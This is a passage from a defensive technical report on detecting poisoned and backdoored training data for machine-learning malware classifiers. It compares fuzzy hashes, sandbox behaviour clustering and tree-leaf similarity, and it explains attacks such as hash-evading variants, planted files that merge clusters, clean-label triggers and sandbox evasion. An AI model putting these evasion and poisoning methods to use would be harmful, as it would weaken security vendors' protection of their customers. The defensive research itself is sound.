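Jakobs and colleagues tested the hashes on real malware and found none of them satisfactory. TLSH was precise only at similarities above 80, which means distances below 60. It did better on harmless software, matching many neighbouring versions of programs such as Firefox. It was also the only hash that reliably recognised system files after an upgrade from Windows 10 to Windows 11, while most of those files scored 0 with ssdeep.

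The largest of these evaluations, *Family ties* (Vitale, van Liebergen et al., 2025), covers 79,993 malicious Windows programs from 1,177 families. It groups them with one method at a time, using a minimum ssdeep score of 70 and a TLSH distance setting of 30. Precision is highest when each group contains only one family, and recall is highest when each family stays in one group. A file alone in its group counts as a pure group, so the table also gives precision without such files.

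| Method | Precision | Precision without single files | Recall | Average size of other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ssdeep | 0.967 | 0.941 | 0.172 | 6.9 |
| TLSH | 0.959 | 0.930 | 0.174 | 7.0 |
| pehash | 0.963 | 0.946 | 0.230 | 9.1 |
| Import hash | 0.873 | 0.838 | 0.321 | 11.1 |

The groups are mostly correct but far too small. TLSH produced 40,025 groups, an average of 34 per family. Some of this splitting is reasonable, since members of a family can differ a lot, but it prevents a vendor from relying on a fuzzy hash to group all of an attacker's variants.

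Clean-label poison consists of benign files, and ssdeep finds fewer matches for those than for malicious files. Corlătescu and colleagues searched for the nearest match to each file in EMBER's test set. ssdeep found a match with the same label for 80% of malicious files but only 51% of benign ones. The remaining benign files had either no match or one with the wrong label.

Comparing every pair of files quickly becomes impractical, because a batch of 100,000 contains about 5 billion pairs. Vitale and colleagues used HAC-T, a clustering method for TLSH whose running time is proportional to *n* log *n* for *n* files. Doubling the number of files slightly more than doubles the running time, while comparing all pairs would take four times as long. With ssdeep, a vendor can index every seven-character run in the digests and compare only digests that share one, since all other pairs score 0. G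 DATA's *An overview of malware hashing algorithms* (2021) reports that people often prefer ssdeep to TLSH because it is faster.

### Grouping files in a training queue

A vendor could apply these methods to new training data as follows:

1. It indexes the digests of vetted programs, known malware and earlier training files.
2. It compares each new file with the index and with other arrivals, and groups files that are within a chosen distance of one another.
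3. Analysts inspect groups that grow suddenly, come mainly from one source or contain both benign and malicious labels.
4. It limits how much each group can influence training.

Mixed labels in a group of similar files are a useful warning of label poisoning. The altered printer software that led to Microsoft's false alarms in 2013 was labelled malicious, while the originals were harmless. If a fuzzy hash had grouped them together, the conflict would have been visible before training. The check can also reveal malware that antivirus engines have missed, because a file labelled benign may closely resemble known malware. Botacin, Moia and colleagues (2021) report in *Understanding Uses and Misuses of Similarity Hashing Functions for Malware Detection* that comparing undetected files with detected ones raised antivirus detection rates by up to 40%.

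No single threshold suits all data. Pagani and colleagues got their best results for finding libraries inside programs by accepting any ssdeep score above 0, whereas Vitale and colleagues required 70. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) settled on 65 for finding copied malware-detection rules, and even that gave an F1 of only 0.77. Those rules are text, so the figure may not apply to programs. A vendor should test several thresholds on its own files, using pairs known to be related or unrelated.

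If file A resembles file B and file B resembles file C, Botacin and colleagues put all three in one group, even though A and C may have little in common. A long enough chain could put unrelated programs in the same group. A vendor can prevent this by requiring every file to be close to one central member of the group.

Files with different bytes can also give the classifier identical input. Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) found many distinct Android apps with the same feature lists in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*. They attribute this to causes such as frequent updates, reused components and online tools that generate apps. Grouping files with identical feature lists, as well as those with similar digests, would therefore catch some variants that fuzzy hashes miss. It would also make accuracy tests more reliable, because a model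 can memorise the label of a training app and repeat it for an identical test app.

### Counting 5,000 variants as one file

The simplest limit gives each group a total weight of 1, so each file in a group of *n* has a weight of 1/*n*. The training program multiplies each file's contribution by its weight.

Suppose 400 benign and 600 malicious files reach a leaf in a boosted-tree model, and every file starts with a 0.5 probability of being malicious. By the rule used in the earlier examples, the leaf's value is

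(600 × 0.5 − 400 × 0.5) / (1,000 × 0.25) = 0.40.

An attacker submits 5,000 variants of one harmless program that also reach this leaf, and all of them get the correct label. Without a limit, the value becomes

(600 × 0.5 − 5,400 × 0.5) / (6,000 × 0.25) = −1.60,

and the leaf now pushes malware towards "benign". If the vendor puts all the variants in one group, each has a weight of 0.0002. Together they add a single benign file to the leaf, and its value stays at 0.40.

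This works only if the hash puts the variants in one group. The table shows what happens if it splits them into several. For simplicity, the 1,000 original files keep their full weight.

| Groups | Total weight of the variants | Value of the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.29 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | −1.31 |

The last row assumes two files per group, the average for TLSH on the malware in the study by Vitale and colleagues. Variants of one program should usually form larger groups. The ransomware variants on VirusTotal, for instance, had very similar code. But an attacker can test variants against a public hash before submitting them.

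CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) lists deduplication among the company's protections against attacks on its models, but doesn't describe the method or measure its effect.

A strict limit would also reduce the weight of legitimate files that resemble each other. Jakobs and colleagues collected 1,341 Windows versions of Firefox, and a vendor would not want a large group of them to count as one file, because a false alarm on Firefox would affect many customers. The vendor could, for example, allow each group a weight of 20 and exempt vetted files from the limit. At that weight, the 5,000 variants would reduce the leaf's value only to 0.35.

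### False matches from installers and libraries

Unrelated programs often contain the same code because their developers used the same tools. Vitale and colleagues found that about 7% of the ssdeep groups with at least two files, and 8% of the TLSH groups, mixed several families. They identified a possible explanation for nearly half of these groups, most often a shared packer, followed by self-extracting archives. One ssdeep group contained 173 files from 19 families, all built with a tool that turns scripts into programs.

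Shared content can also link malware to harmless software. Jakobs and colleagues traced matches between malware and operating-system files to identical icons, libraries included in programs written in Go, and standard functions that Microsoft's compiler adds.

These errors could make poisoning easier if a vendor limits each group's weight. For example, if 2,000 unrelated harmless programs use the same installer, they may be grouped together. If the group then counts as one file, the model has almost no harmless examples of that installer. It may raise false alarms, and a few planted files that avoid the group can have a large influence.

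As a simple remedy, Vitale and colleagues tried leaving every file built with a known tool ungrouped. Precision rose to 0.991 for ssdeep and 0.987 for TLSH. However, this excluded 35,766 files, or 45% of the collection, and an attacker could use one of those tools to escape the limit. It might be better to unpack the files and compare their contents, or to ignore code that the vendor recognises as part of a common tool. This requires a large collection of harmless code, which slides from Botconf (2025), a malware research conference, also recommend for comparing malware on a large scale.

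### Attacks on the hashes

An attacker who wants to avoid the limit needs variants that look unrelated, which are fairly easy to make when the similarity check uses ssdeep. *BCD* (2021) notes that swapping selected bytes can completely change the digest while most of the file stays the same.

Generating many variants also takes little effort. CrowdStrike tests its own detectors with a tool that can produce millions of unique, working samples. One of the tool's methods adds a megabyte of English words to a program. This makes a 100-kilobyte program about eleven times as large, so ssdeep can no longer compare it with the original. An import hash would still match, because the added text doesn't change the list of imports. A vendor that uses several similarity checks therefore forces the attacker to change several parts of the program at once.

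An attacker may also want unrelated files to look alike. *Essential Characteristics of Approximate matching algorithms* (2021) cites a published collision attack on sdhash, another fuzzy hash, which compares unusual byte sequences. If an attacker could place a harmless program in a group of known malware, a vendor that copied labels within groups would label that program malicious. A similarity match should therefore lead to a review and never assign a label by itself.

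An attacker can also exploit the limit on a group's weight. Suppose a group contains 20 genuine versions of a program and its total weight is capped at 20. If the attacker adds 980 lookalikes, each file's weight falls to 0.02, and the genuine versions together count for only 0.4. They lose almost all their influence on training, even though the attacker hasn't altered them. The vendor could prevent this for programs it has vetted by exempting their files from the limit.

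### Triggers in unrelated programs

Fuzzy hashes are least useful when an attacker puts the same trigger into many unrelated programs. Suppose a trigger sets ten header fields of four bytes each. Changing one field affects eight of TLSH's five-byte windows, so the whole trigger affects at most 80. A program of 500,000 bytes has almost 500,000 windows, so more than 99.98% of them stay the same. The hashes of two unrelated programs therefore remain dissimilar after both receive the trigger. The vendor would put each planted file in a separate group, and each file would keep its full weight.

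Some triggers add more than a few header values. Shapira and colleagues added three extra sections to each planted file, and Lan and colleagues added the same small file to many Android apps. Hashing each part of a program separately could expose such additions, even with an ordinary cryptographic hash, because identical parts would turn up in hundreds of unrelated programs. *FirmwareDroid* (2021), a system for analysing Android software, already computes separate TLSH digests for an app's resources and libraries. An attacker whose trigger depends only on the size or number of the added parts could avoid matches by filling them with different data each time.

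Comparing each planted file with its original may work better. An attacker who modifies existing programs creates near-copies of files the vendor may already have. If 600 unrelated programs each arrive slightly altered, the vendor can list the differences between each copy and its original. Hundreds of pairs with the same new values in the same fields would reveal the trigger. Ordinary updates also resemble earlier versions, but they usually change the program's code and have a valid signature if the publisher signs its software. An attacker could avoid this check by using programs the vendor has never seen.

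The evaluations by Pagani, Jakobs, Vitale and their colleagues included no planted poison, so they don't show what share of poisoned files any of these methods would find. Dolejš and colleagues used TLSH to look for near-duplicates, but the detection rates they report are for classifiers. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) could not include ssdeep and TLSH because it used EMBER, which lacks the program files these hashes need. Many backdoor experiments have the same limitation. However, Severi and colleagues put triggers into 75 real harmless programs, which would be enough for a first test of whether a fuzzy hash can match each altered file to its original.

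## Behavioural similarity

A malware author can repack a program until no fuzzy hash links it to earlier versions, but the new file must still do what the old one did. A vendor can therefore run each file in a sandbox and compare actions instead of bytes. This gives every file in the training queue a second set of neighbours, the files that behave like it, and their labels may differ from those of the files with similar bytes.

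### Turning a sandbox run into a record

Sandboxes log system calls (a program's requests to the operating system). Raw logs are hard to compare, because one program may read 256 bytes in a single call while another makes 256 calls for one byte each. *Scalable, Behavior-Based Malware Clustering* (Bayer, Milani Comparetti and colleagues, 2009) reduces the log to a list of objects, such as files, registry keys and network connections, and the operations the program performed on them. The system maps 130 functions to 55 operations. It ignores repetition and most of the order of calls, so shuffling or repeating them doesn't disguise a program. It also tracks where data come from. If a file name came from a random number generator, the system replaces the name with a placeholder, so two runs of the same program still match.

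The result is a set of features for each file. The Jaccard index measures the similarity of two sets as the number of shared features divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Here are two short invented records:

| Action | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies itself to the system folder | Yes | Yes |
| Adds itself to the programs that start with Windows | Yes | Yes |
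| Lists the user's documents | Yes | Yes |
| Opens a network port | Yes | Yes |
| Contacts server 1 | Yes | No |
| Contacts server 2 | No | Yes |

The files share four of six features, so their similarity is 0.67. Bayer and colleagues use a threshold of 0.7, so a change of server would be enough to separate these two files. To reduce this problem, they discard any feature that occurs in only one file in the collection. If no other file contacts either server, both server features disappear and the similarity rises to 1.

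Other systems keep the order of events. *Automatic Analysis of Malware Behavior using Machine Learning* (Rieck, Trinius and colleagues, 2011) describes Malheur, an open-source tool that writes each system call as a short numeric instruction, with the general part first and details such as file names later. The user chooses how much detail to compare. At the coarsest level, contacting two different servers counts as the same instruction.

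Malheur then records which short sequences of instructions occur. With sequences of two, a program that executes instructions 1, 2, 1, 2 contains the pairs 1–2 and 2–1 but not 1–1 or 2–2, so its record is (0, 1, 1, 0). The tool scales every record to the same length, so distances range from 0 for identical records to √2 for records with no sequences in common.

A third option is a graph with system calls as points and the flow of data between them as links, as shown in conference slides from SysSec (2012), a European research network. Such a graph can distinguish a program that reads a document and sends it over the network from one that reads a document and sends something else.

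### Clustering large collections

Comparing all pairs of 75,692 files would take about 2.9 billion calculations. Bayer and colleagues avoid most of them with locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar sets a high chance of receiving the same hash. Each of their hashes combines ten values, and two files with similarity *v* agree on all ten with probability v¹⁰. The program repeats this with 90 different hashes, so the chance of at least one match is

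1 − (1 − v¹⁰)⁹⁰.

This is 92% for a similarity of 0.7 and about 1% for 0.4. The program calculates the exact similarity only for pairs that match. It made 66.5 million calculations and finished in 2 hours and 18 minutes, not counting the time to run the files.

The researchers measured accuracy on 2,658 malicious files for which most of six antivirus programs agreed on the family. Their method produced 87 groups, compared with 84 in the reference, with a precision of 0.984 and a recall of 0.930. Grouping the files by raw system calls reached a precision of only 0.874 and a recall of 0.750 at the best threshold.

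These results probably overstate how well the method works. Four groups contained 86% of the files, and files on which antivirus programs agree may be easier to group. The researchers also corrected the reference by hand using reports from the same sandbox, so it wasn't independent of the behaviour it was meant to check.

Behaviour can still group related files whose bytes differ. The two largest groups contained 2,006 files of Allaple, a worm that rewrites its own code so that its copies differ. Antivirus programs gave these files inconsistent variant names, but the clustering separated two real variants, one of which tried more ways of spreading. A vendor that limits each group's weight could therefore count these files as two groups. As with fuzzy hashes, the limit would not stop a trigger planted in unrelated harmless programs.

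Malheur saves time by representing dense groups with typical records, called prototypes. It compares each day's files with the prototypes of known groups and clusters only the files that match none. This cut memory use by 94% and let Rieck and colleagues process 33,000 reports in less than 25 minutes. The tool's page, *Malheur*, suggests filtering files this way before analysts inspect them.

Newer work has not settled how well such systems hold up over time. Raguvir S, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Malware Clustering in the Wild* and found that very few studies consider drift, wrong labels or unbalanced features.

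### When static and behavioural neighbours disagree

A vendor could find each new file's ten nearest neighbours by static similarity and its ten nearest by behaviour, then compare the two groups' labels. If nine of the static neighbours are malicious but only one of the behavioural neighbours is, an analyst should review the file before it enters the training set. The table lists possible explanations for the main kinds of disagreement.

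| Static neighbours | Behavioural neighbours | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Benign | Harmless file made to resemble malware; legitimate packed program; malware that hid its behaviour |
| Benign | Malicious | Malware added to a copy of a legitimate program; legitimate tool with unusual powers |
| None | Malicious | Known malware in a new disguise |
| Malicious | None, because the file did nothing | Broken variant; missing component; malware that detected the sandbox |

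The first row matters most for clean-label backdoors, because harmless files that resemble malware were the most effective at planting them. If the attacker puts the trigger in ordinary harmless files instead, both sets of neighbours will probably be benign and the check will find nothing.

The ransomware variants on VirusTotal that could not run belong in the last row. A sandbox could have shown that these files encrypted nothing, which would have given vendors a reason to keep them out of training. But an inactive file isn't necessarily harmless. Slides by Zanero describe Reanimator, a system that searches a program's code for functions known from other malware, including functions that didn't run in the sandbox. If it finds a match, a vendor has reason to keep the malicious label even if the sandbox recorded no malicious behaviour.

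Saul and colleagues recently measured how the two kinds of evidence compare. The table gives monthly averages on BODMAS files that had usable sandbox reports.

| Detector | Malware caught | Harmless files falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, static features | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Boosted trees, behavioural features | 91.3% | 2.51% |
| Behavioural rules | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Behavioural rules and language model | 93.6% | 0.24% |
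| Trident (majority vote of static trees, rules and language model) | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The majority vote outperformed every other method in the table, which suggests that static and behavioural detectors often make mistakes on different files. A disagreement between them is therefore informative. But none of these tests included poisoned files, so they don't show how many a vendor would find by looking for such disagreements.

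Reviewing every disagreement would also take time. In a batch with 50,000 harmless files, the behavioural rules would falsely flag about 800, which would take an analyst ten days to review at 80 files a day. Legitimate programs often do things that look suspicious. For example, the language model treated a change to internet proxy settings as a sign of malware, but a rule based on that behaviour flagged 158 of 7,006 harmless files.

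### Planting files that join clusters

An attacker can also poison the clustering. Bayer and colleagues use single-linkage clustering, which joins two groups if any member of one is close enough to any member of the other. A single file placed between two groups can therefore merge them.

Suppose the closest members of two groups each perform ten actions, eight of them shared. Their Jaccard similarity is 8/12, or 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 keeps the groups separate. If an attacker plants a file that performs all 12 actions, its similarity to each of the two members is 10/12, or 0.83, so the two groups merge.

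Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) tested this attack on Malheur in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*. They started with records of real malware and only added actions, so that the planted files would remain malicious and a vendor would still collect them. At each step, they designed candidate files midway between neighbouring groups. In the most effective version of the attack, they chose the candidate that changed the clustering most.

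The first dataset contained 3,131 malicious files collected up to August 2009. The researchers used half of them to set Malheur's distance threshold and attacked the clustering of the other half, repeating the experiment five times with different splits. Without poison, Malheur found 40 clusters. Planting files equal to 2% of that half, or about 30 files, reduced this to 5, and planting 5% left a single cluster. Adding random actions to randomly chosen malware had no effect, because each planted file formed its own cluster.

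The attack did less damage to a second dataset of 657 files from five families common in 2013, where it never merged all the clusters. Biggio and colleagues suggest that this dataset had too few features to build good bridges, though it had only slightly fewer than the first, 78 compared with 85. They also understate the damage, reporting that 250 pairs among 329 files changed their grouping. Their formula gives the square root of twice the number of changed pairs, so a value of 250 means that about 31,000 of the 54,000 possible pairs changed, or 58%.

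The experiment favoured the attacker in several ways. The attacker knew all the data and the exact threshold, and the researchers used Malheur's coarsest records, switched off its prototypes, and altered feature lists without building and running the programs. This last simplification matters less than it did for static triggers, since malware authors can easily add actions to their own programs. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2013), an earlier study by the same group, reports that one version of the attack tended to choose clusters too far apart for a single file to connect.

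The damage to a classifier depends on how the vendor uses the clusters. If each cluster has a total weight of 1 in training, merging 40 malware clusters reduces their combined weight from 40 to 1. About 80 planted files could then remove most of the influence of more than 1,500 genuine ones. Requiring each file to be close to a central member of its cluster, as with fuzzy-hash groups, would make a single bridge less effective.

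### Checking the entropy of the cluster tree

Guralnik, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Hierarchical Malware Classification Systems*, propose checking how much each new file would change the existing clusters. Single-linkage clustering produces a tree, in which small groups join into larger ones as the permitted distance increases. Entropy measures how much the tree divides the files. For a tree with one level of groups, their formula becomes

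H = −Σ [(n_B − 1) / n] ln(n_B / n),

where *n* is the number of files and n_B is the number in group *B*. For trees with more levels, the formula adds the entropy within each group, weighted by the group's share of the files.

Suppose 40 files form four groups of ten. The entropy is 4 × (9/40) × ln 4, or 1.25. It falls to 0.95 if a new file merges two of the groups, and to 0 if all the files end up in one group.

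The vendor builds the tree with and without each new file, compares the entropy for the existing files only, and rejects the new file if the difference is too large. A harmless new file can also connect two clusters, as new variants often do with small groups, so the vendor can ignore merges below a chosen distance.

Guralnik and colleagues tested the idea only on artificial two-dimensional points, not on malware. One dataset had 60 points in two banana-shaped groups, and the other had 51 points arranged in clear levels. They started with 75% of the points and added the rest one at a time, mixed with poison at a frequency of 25% or 50%. They ran each test ten times and counted any change in entropy above the chosen distance as a detection.

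The check worked very well on the data with clear levels and less well on the other set. The researchers call the work "very preliminary". Poison was also far more common in the tests than the 2% that damaged Malheur, so the tests are little guide to false alarms when almost every new file is genuine. As with drift monitoring, an attacker might add poison gradually, so the vendor should compare the tree with an older, vetted version too.

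### What a sandbox misses

All these methods depend on the file behaving normally in the sandbox. The *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists many malware families that check where they are running. Astaroth, for example, looks for Windows product IDs that sandboxes use and for usernames associated with analysts' machines. Malware that finds such signs can stop or act harmlessly, so its record resembles that of a broken or benign file.

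Components missing from a sandbox can make unrelated files look alike. Bayer and colleagues' sandbox could run only modern Windows programs, and Windows tried to open everything else in its emulator for DOS, an older system. The emulator's activity put 179 different DOS files into one cluster. Dialers, which make calls through a modem, had no modem, but the system still grouped them correctly by their other actions. Limited network access causes similar problems. The sandbox let programs download from the web and contact chat servers, but it sent all other traffic to a substitute server. A program that needed a particular reply from another server might have done nothing more without it.

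Short sandbox runs miss delayed actions, while longer ones take more machine time. At two minutes per file, the time that Severi and colleagues used, a vendor would need 139 sandboxes running constantly to process 100,000 files a day. Running only one file from each group with near-identical static features would save time, but the vendor would miss any file that behaves differently from the rest of its group.

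Using several sandboxes helps only partly. Saul and colleagues drew on reports from seven sandboxes and still lacked usable ones for nearly half of the benign BODMAS files. Excluding every file without a report would keep out planted files that behavioural checks can't examine, but it would also remove much of the legitimate software that the classifier needs for training.

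## Tree-path similarity

A vendor whose classifier consists of boosted trees can also compare files by the paths they follow through the trees. This requires no sandbox and uses only features the vendor already extracts. It also finds neighbours for the many benign files that fuzzy hashes cannot match. But the result depends on the model, which a poisoning attack tries to change.

### Counting shared leaves

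Every file ends in one leaf of each tree, so a model with *T* trees turns the file into a list of *T* leaf numbers. Tree-path similarity, also called leaf similarity, is

(number of trees in which two files reach the same leaf) / *T*.

Suppose a model has five trees. One file reaches leaves (3, 7, 2, 5, 1) and another reaches (3, 7, 4, 5, 6). They match in three trees, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

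*Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels* (Aumon, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) traces this measure to Leo Breiman, who introduced it for random forests. The paper explains that training selects tests that help predict the label. Two files that keep reaching the same leaves are therefore alike in the features that matter for the prediction, though they may differ in others.

Leaf similarity can differ from the distance between raw features. Two programs of 5 and 50 megabytes are far apart in file size, but if the trees only test whether a file is larger than 1 megabyte, the difference doesn't affect which leaves they reach. A tiny difference in a feature can still separate two files if a test's cut-off lies between their values. Leaf similarity also doesn't depend on the scale of the features, because measuring size in bytes instead of megabytes doesn't change how a tree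 separates the files.

Files that share leaves can still get different scores. In the invented model with one tree for compression and one for digital signatures, a signed installer and an unsigned compressed file share the compression leaf, so their similarity is 0.5. But the installer's probability of being malicious is 0.46, and the unsigned file's is 0.87. An unsigned, uncompressed file shares no leaf with the installer, but its probability is 0.38, so the model classifies both as benign.

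According to *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), the measure depends on the depth and number of the trees. Very shallow trees put most files in the same few leaves, while very deep ones separate almost all of them. The basic formula counts every tree equally, but some trees in a boosted model change the score much more than others. Aumon and colleagues describe versions that give trees or leaves different weights.

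A vendor can find neighbours quickly by keeping a list of the files in each leaf and comparing a new file only with files that share a leaf with it. Aumon and colleagues used this approach to calculate exact similarities for hundreds of thousands of samples on ordinary processors. They report that time and memory grow almost in proportion to the number of samples, but this requires leaves to stay small. If 600,000 files pass through a tree with 64 leaves, each leaf holds an average of 9,375 files, so the lists save much less work.

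### EMBERSim

Corlătescu and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike applied leaf similarity to Windows programs in 2023. As far as they knew, nobody in security research had used it to compare programs before. They trained a classifier on EMBER 2018 with XGBoost, software for building boosted trees. The model had 2,048 trees, each up to 17 levels deep, and its area under the ROC curve was 0.9966 on the test set.

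They then found the 100 files most similar to each of the 200,000 test files and counted how many had the same label. On average, 92.8 of the 100 were benign for a benign test file, and 96.3 were malicious for a malicious one. The averages for ssdeep were only 19.8 and 61.0, largely because they counted a file only if its ssdeep score was above 0, and many test files have few such matches.

The advantage on benign files is useful against clean-label poisoning, in which all the planted files are benign. However, the test favours leaf similarity because the trees were trained to separate benign files from malware, so much of the result reflects the classifier's accuracy.

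The results for the single nearest neighbour are less reliable, because the collection that Corlătescu and colleagues searched included the test files, so a file could have matched itself. The nearest neighbour by leaf similarity had the right label for every test file. Self-matches would have little effect on the figures for 100 neighbours.

#### Tests with malware tags

Corlătescu and colleagues also checked whether neighbouring files belonged to the same malware family. They collected antivirus verdicts from VirusTotal and used AVClass to convert the vendors' different names into standard tags. They added tags that often occur together, ranked each file's family tags, and compared each file's ranked list with those of its neighbours.

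The stricter version of this test used EMBER's 200,000 unlabelled files as queries and searched only the training files. The table shows the average share of neighbours whose ranked tags matched exactly.

| Neighbours examined | Files without malware tags | Files with malware tags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 61.2% |

Corlătescu and colleagues treated files without tags as benign and counted any two of them as a perfect match, so a web browser and a printer driver would match perfectly. The first column of results therefore doesn't measure whether the benign programs were related. The second column is more informative and shows that leaf similarity is good at finding related malware but far from good enough for copying family names automatically.

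A repeat of the label test used 129,013 Android apps from the Drebin dataset and 1,024 trees. On average, 99.5 of a benign app's 100 nearest neighbours were also benign, but only 71.2 of a malicious app's were also malicious. Only 4% of the apps were malicious, so malware from a small family may not have had 100 close relatives in the dataset.

#### A conflicting result from 2026

*A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* repeated the label test on EMBER files with a model of 100 trees. The table gives the average number of neighbours, out of 100, with the same label.

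| Method | Benign files | Malicious files |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf similarity, 2,048 trees (Corlătescu and colleagues) | 92.8 | 96.3 |
| Leaf similarity, 100 trees | 75.1 | 67.8 |
| Leaf similarity, 100 trees, with the malware family as a feature | 98.3 | 97.7 |
| Distance in a neural-network classifier | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| Distance in an autoencoder | 78.7 | 79.7 |

The study suggests that EMBERSim did so well because its model received the malware family as a feature. Only malware has a family, so this feature would nearly reveal the label. But Corlătescu and colleagues say they used EMBER's conventional features. Model size could also explain the gap. With 100 trees, leaf similarity has only 101 possible values, so many files tie for a place among the nearest neighbours. Testing models of different sizes on the same split of the data would help settle the question.

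The study also reports that leaf numbers cluster malware families poorly, but it measured this with Euclidean distance, which treats the numbers as quantities when they are only names. In the five-tree example, renumbering leaf 4 of the third tree as leaf 40 would raise the Euclidean distance between the two files from 5.4 to 38.3 but leave their leaf similarity at 0.6.

### Checking new training files

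Corlătescu and colleagues did not test leaf similarity on poisoned data. The three checks below are inferred from how the trees work, and their detection rates are unknown.

#### Benign files whose neighbours are malware

A vendor can pass each new file through its current model and find the 100 most similar files in the existing training set. If the new file is labelled benign but most of those 100 are malicious, an analyst should look at it. It may be malware that antivirus engines have missed, or a harmless file that an attacker made to resemble malware.

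The EMBERSim results give an idea of the review workload. For 1% of the files without malware tags, at most 34 of the 100 nearest neighbours were also untagged, so at least 66 were malware. At that rate, about 500 ordinary files in a batch with 50,000 benign files would have this many malware neighbours. One analyst reviewing 80 files a day could check them in just over six days.

If an attacker added 1,000 harmless files that resembled malware and all of them met the condition, those files would make up two thirds of the list. Their labels would be correct, so the vendor should also check whether files on the list share feature values. An attacker could keep the poisoned files off the list by planting the trigger in ordinary benign files, but this considerably reduced the backdoor's success rate in Utomo and colleagues' tests on EMBER 2024.

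#### Leaves filled by one source

A vendor can also count the new files that reach each leaf and check who submitted them. Suppose a leaf normally receives 50 files per batch from 40 accounts, but now receives 600, of which 550 come from one account. The tests that lead to the leaf show which combination of feature values the files share. Monitoring each feature separately could miss that combination if each value is common by itself.

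A model with 500 trees of 64 leaves has 32,000 leaves to monitor. If each leaf had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm per batch, the vendor would get about 32 false alarms per batch. It could reduce that number by requiring the same group of files to cause alarms in several trees. But trees often test the same features, so their leaves overlap heavily, and alarms in several trees are weaker evidence than alarms from several independent tests would be.

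#### Files that share leaves but not bytes

A group with high leaf similarity but unrelated fuzzy hashes could contain different programs with the same trigger, or malware that its author has rewritten several times. But most such groups will probably be harmless, since unrelated programs built with the same compiler can have similar features, and the trees ignore many differences between programs.

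A vendor should therefore be careful about limiting such a group's total weight in training. Giving less weight to near-copies of one program does little harm because they add little variety. But programs that reach the same leaves may be entirely different, and those differences may be needed to train the next model.

### Tracing a wrong prediction to training files

If malware gets past a new model, the vendor can use leaf similarity to get a first indication of which training files caused the mistake. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) argues that a random forest's votes resemble a weighted average of the training labels, with more weight on files similar to the one being classified. Boosted trees are more complicated, because each tree depends on the errors left by earlier ones. Influence estimation tries to measure how much each training file changed a particular prediction.

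The most direct way to measure a training file's influence on a prediction is to remove the file, retrain the model and compare the predictions. Doing this for millions of files would take far too long. In *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018), Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues save time by assuming that removing one file doesn't change the tests in the trees. Their first method, LeafRefit, recalculates the leaf values without the file. Their second, LeafInfluence, calculates how the prediction would respond to a very small change in the file's weight.

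Both methods must follow the effects through later trees. A changed leaf value alters the predictions for every training file in that leaf, which changes the errors that the next tree corrects. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, developed a faster method, BoostIn, that ignores these knock-on effects. It counts a tree only if the training file and the misclassified file reach the same leaf. Leaving out the learning rate and a constant that limits leaf values, the training file's influence in that tree is

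(p_e − y_e) × [(p_i − y_i) + p_i(1 − p_i)v] / Σp(1 − p).

In this formula, *e* is the misclassified file, *i* is the training file, and *v* is the leaf's value. Each *y* is 1 for malware and 0 for a benign file. The probability p_e is the model's prediction after this tree, while p_i and the probabilities in the sum are its predictions for the training files before this tree. BoostIn adds up the results for all trees. A negative total means the training file made the prediction worse.

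#### Why planted files can have little influence individually

The leaf for version 38 in the earlier backdoor example contains 102 benign files, 100 of them planted, and 2 malicious ones. Its value is −1.92, which lowers the malicious probability of malware with the trigger from 0.82 to 0.40. By the formula, each planted file has an influence of

(0.40 − 1) × (0.5 − 0.25 × 1.923) / 26 ≈ −0.0004.

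Removing one planted file raises the leaf's value by only 0.0007, because the other 99 keep it almost the same. Adding up the effects of removing each of the 100 files separately gives about 0.07, but removing them all together raises the value by 1.92, back to 0.

The two malicious files in the leaf push the prediction the right way, with an influence of about +0.023 each, roughly 50 times as large as a planted file's. A vendor should therefore rank files by how much they harmed the prediction, not by the absolute size of their influence. The planted files could still rank high on that list, because a benign file in a leaf with 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious files changes that leaf's value by only about 0.0002, less than a third as much as a planted file changes the trigger's leaf.

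The vendor can then look for feature values shared by the most harmful files, remove those files as a group and retrain. If the new model detects the malware, the group probably caused the mistake. But removing many benign files can also make the model more likely to flag any file, so the vendor should check whether removing a similar group without the suspected trigger has the same effect.

#### How accurate the methods are

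Sharchilev and colleagues tested their assumption on census data by comparing LeafRefit's ranking of influential samples with the ranking from actual retraining. The rankings agreed perfectly (1.00) when removing a sample left the trees' tests unchanged, but agreement fell to 0.10 when the tests changed. This drop matters for backdoors because planted files may be the reason a tree tests for the trigger at all. LeafInfluence scored 1.00 in both cases, but only at predicting the effects of very small changes in weight.

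They also reversed the labels of 3,500 or 4,000 training samples in three datasets, then looked for the samples that had harmed particular predictions. Their methods found these samples much better than methods that looked for wrong labels in general.

Brophy and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 22 datasets with four popular boosted-tree programs. In one test, they removed the 0.1% to 2% of training samples that had most helped a prediction, retrained the model and measured how much worse the prediction became. The table ranks the methods on this and three other tests, using the 13 smaller datasets on which they could run every method. LeafInfSP is a simplified LeafInfluence that ignores most knock-on effects, and TreeSim ranks samples by a weighted form of leaf similarity and by whether their labels match.

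| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the samples that most helped one prediction | LeafRefit ranked first; BoostIn and LeafInfluence did about equally well |
| Change the labels of those samples | LeafRefit ranked first; LeafInfluence and TreeSim ranked above BoostIn |
| Remove the samples that most helped many predictions | BoostIn and LeafInfSP ranked highest |
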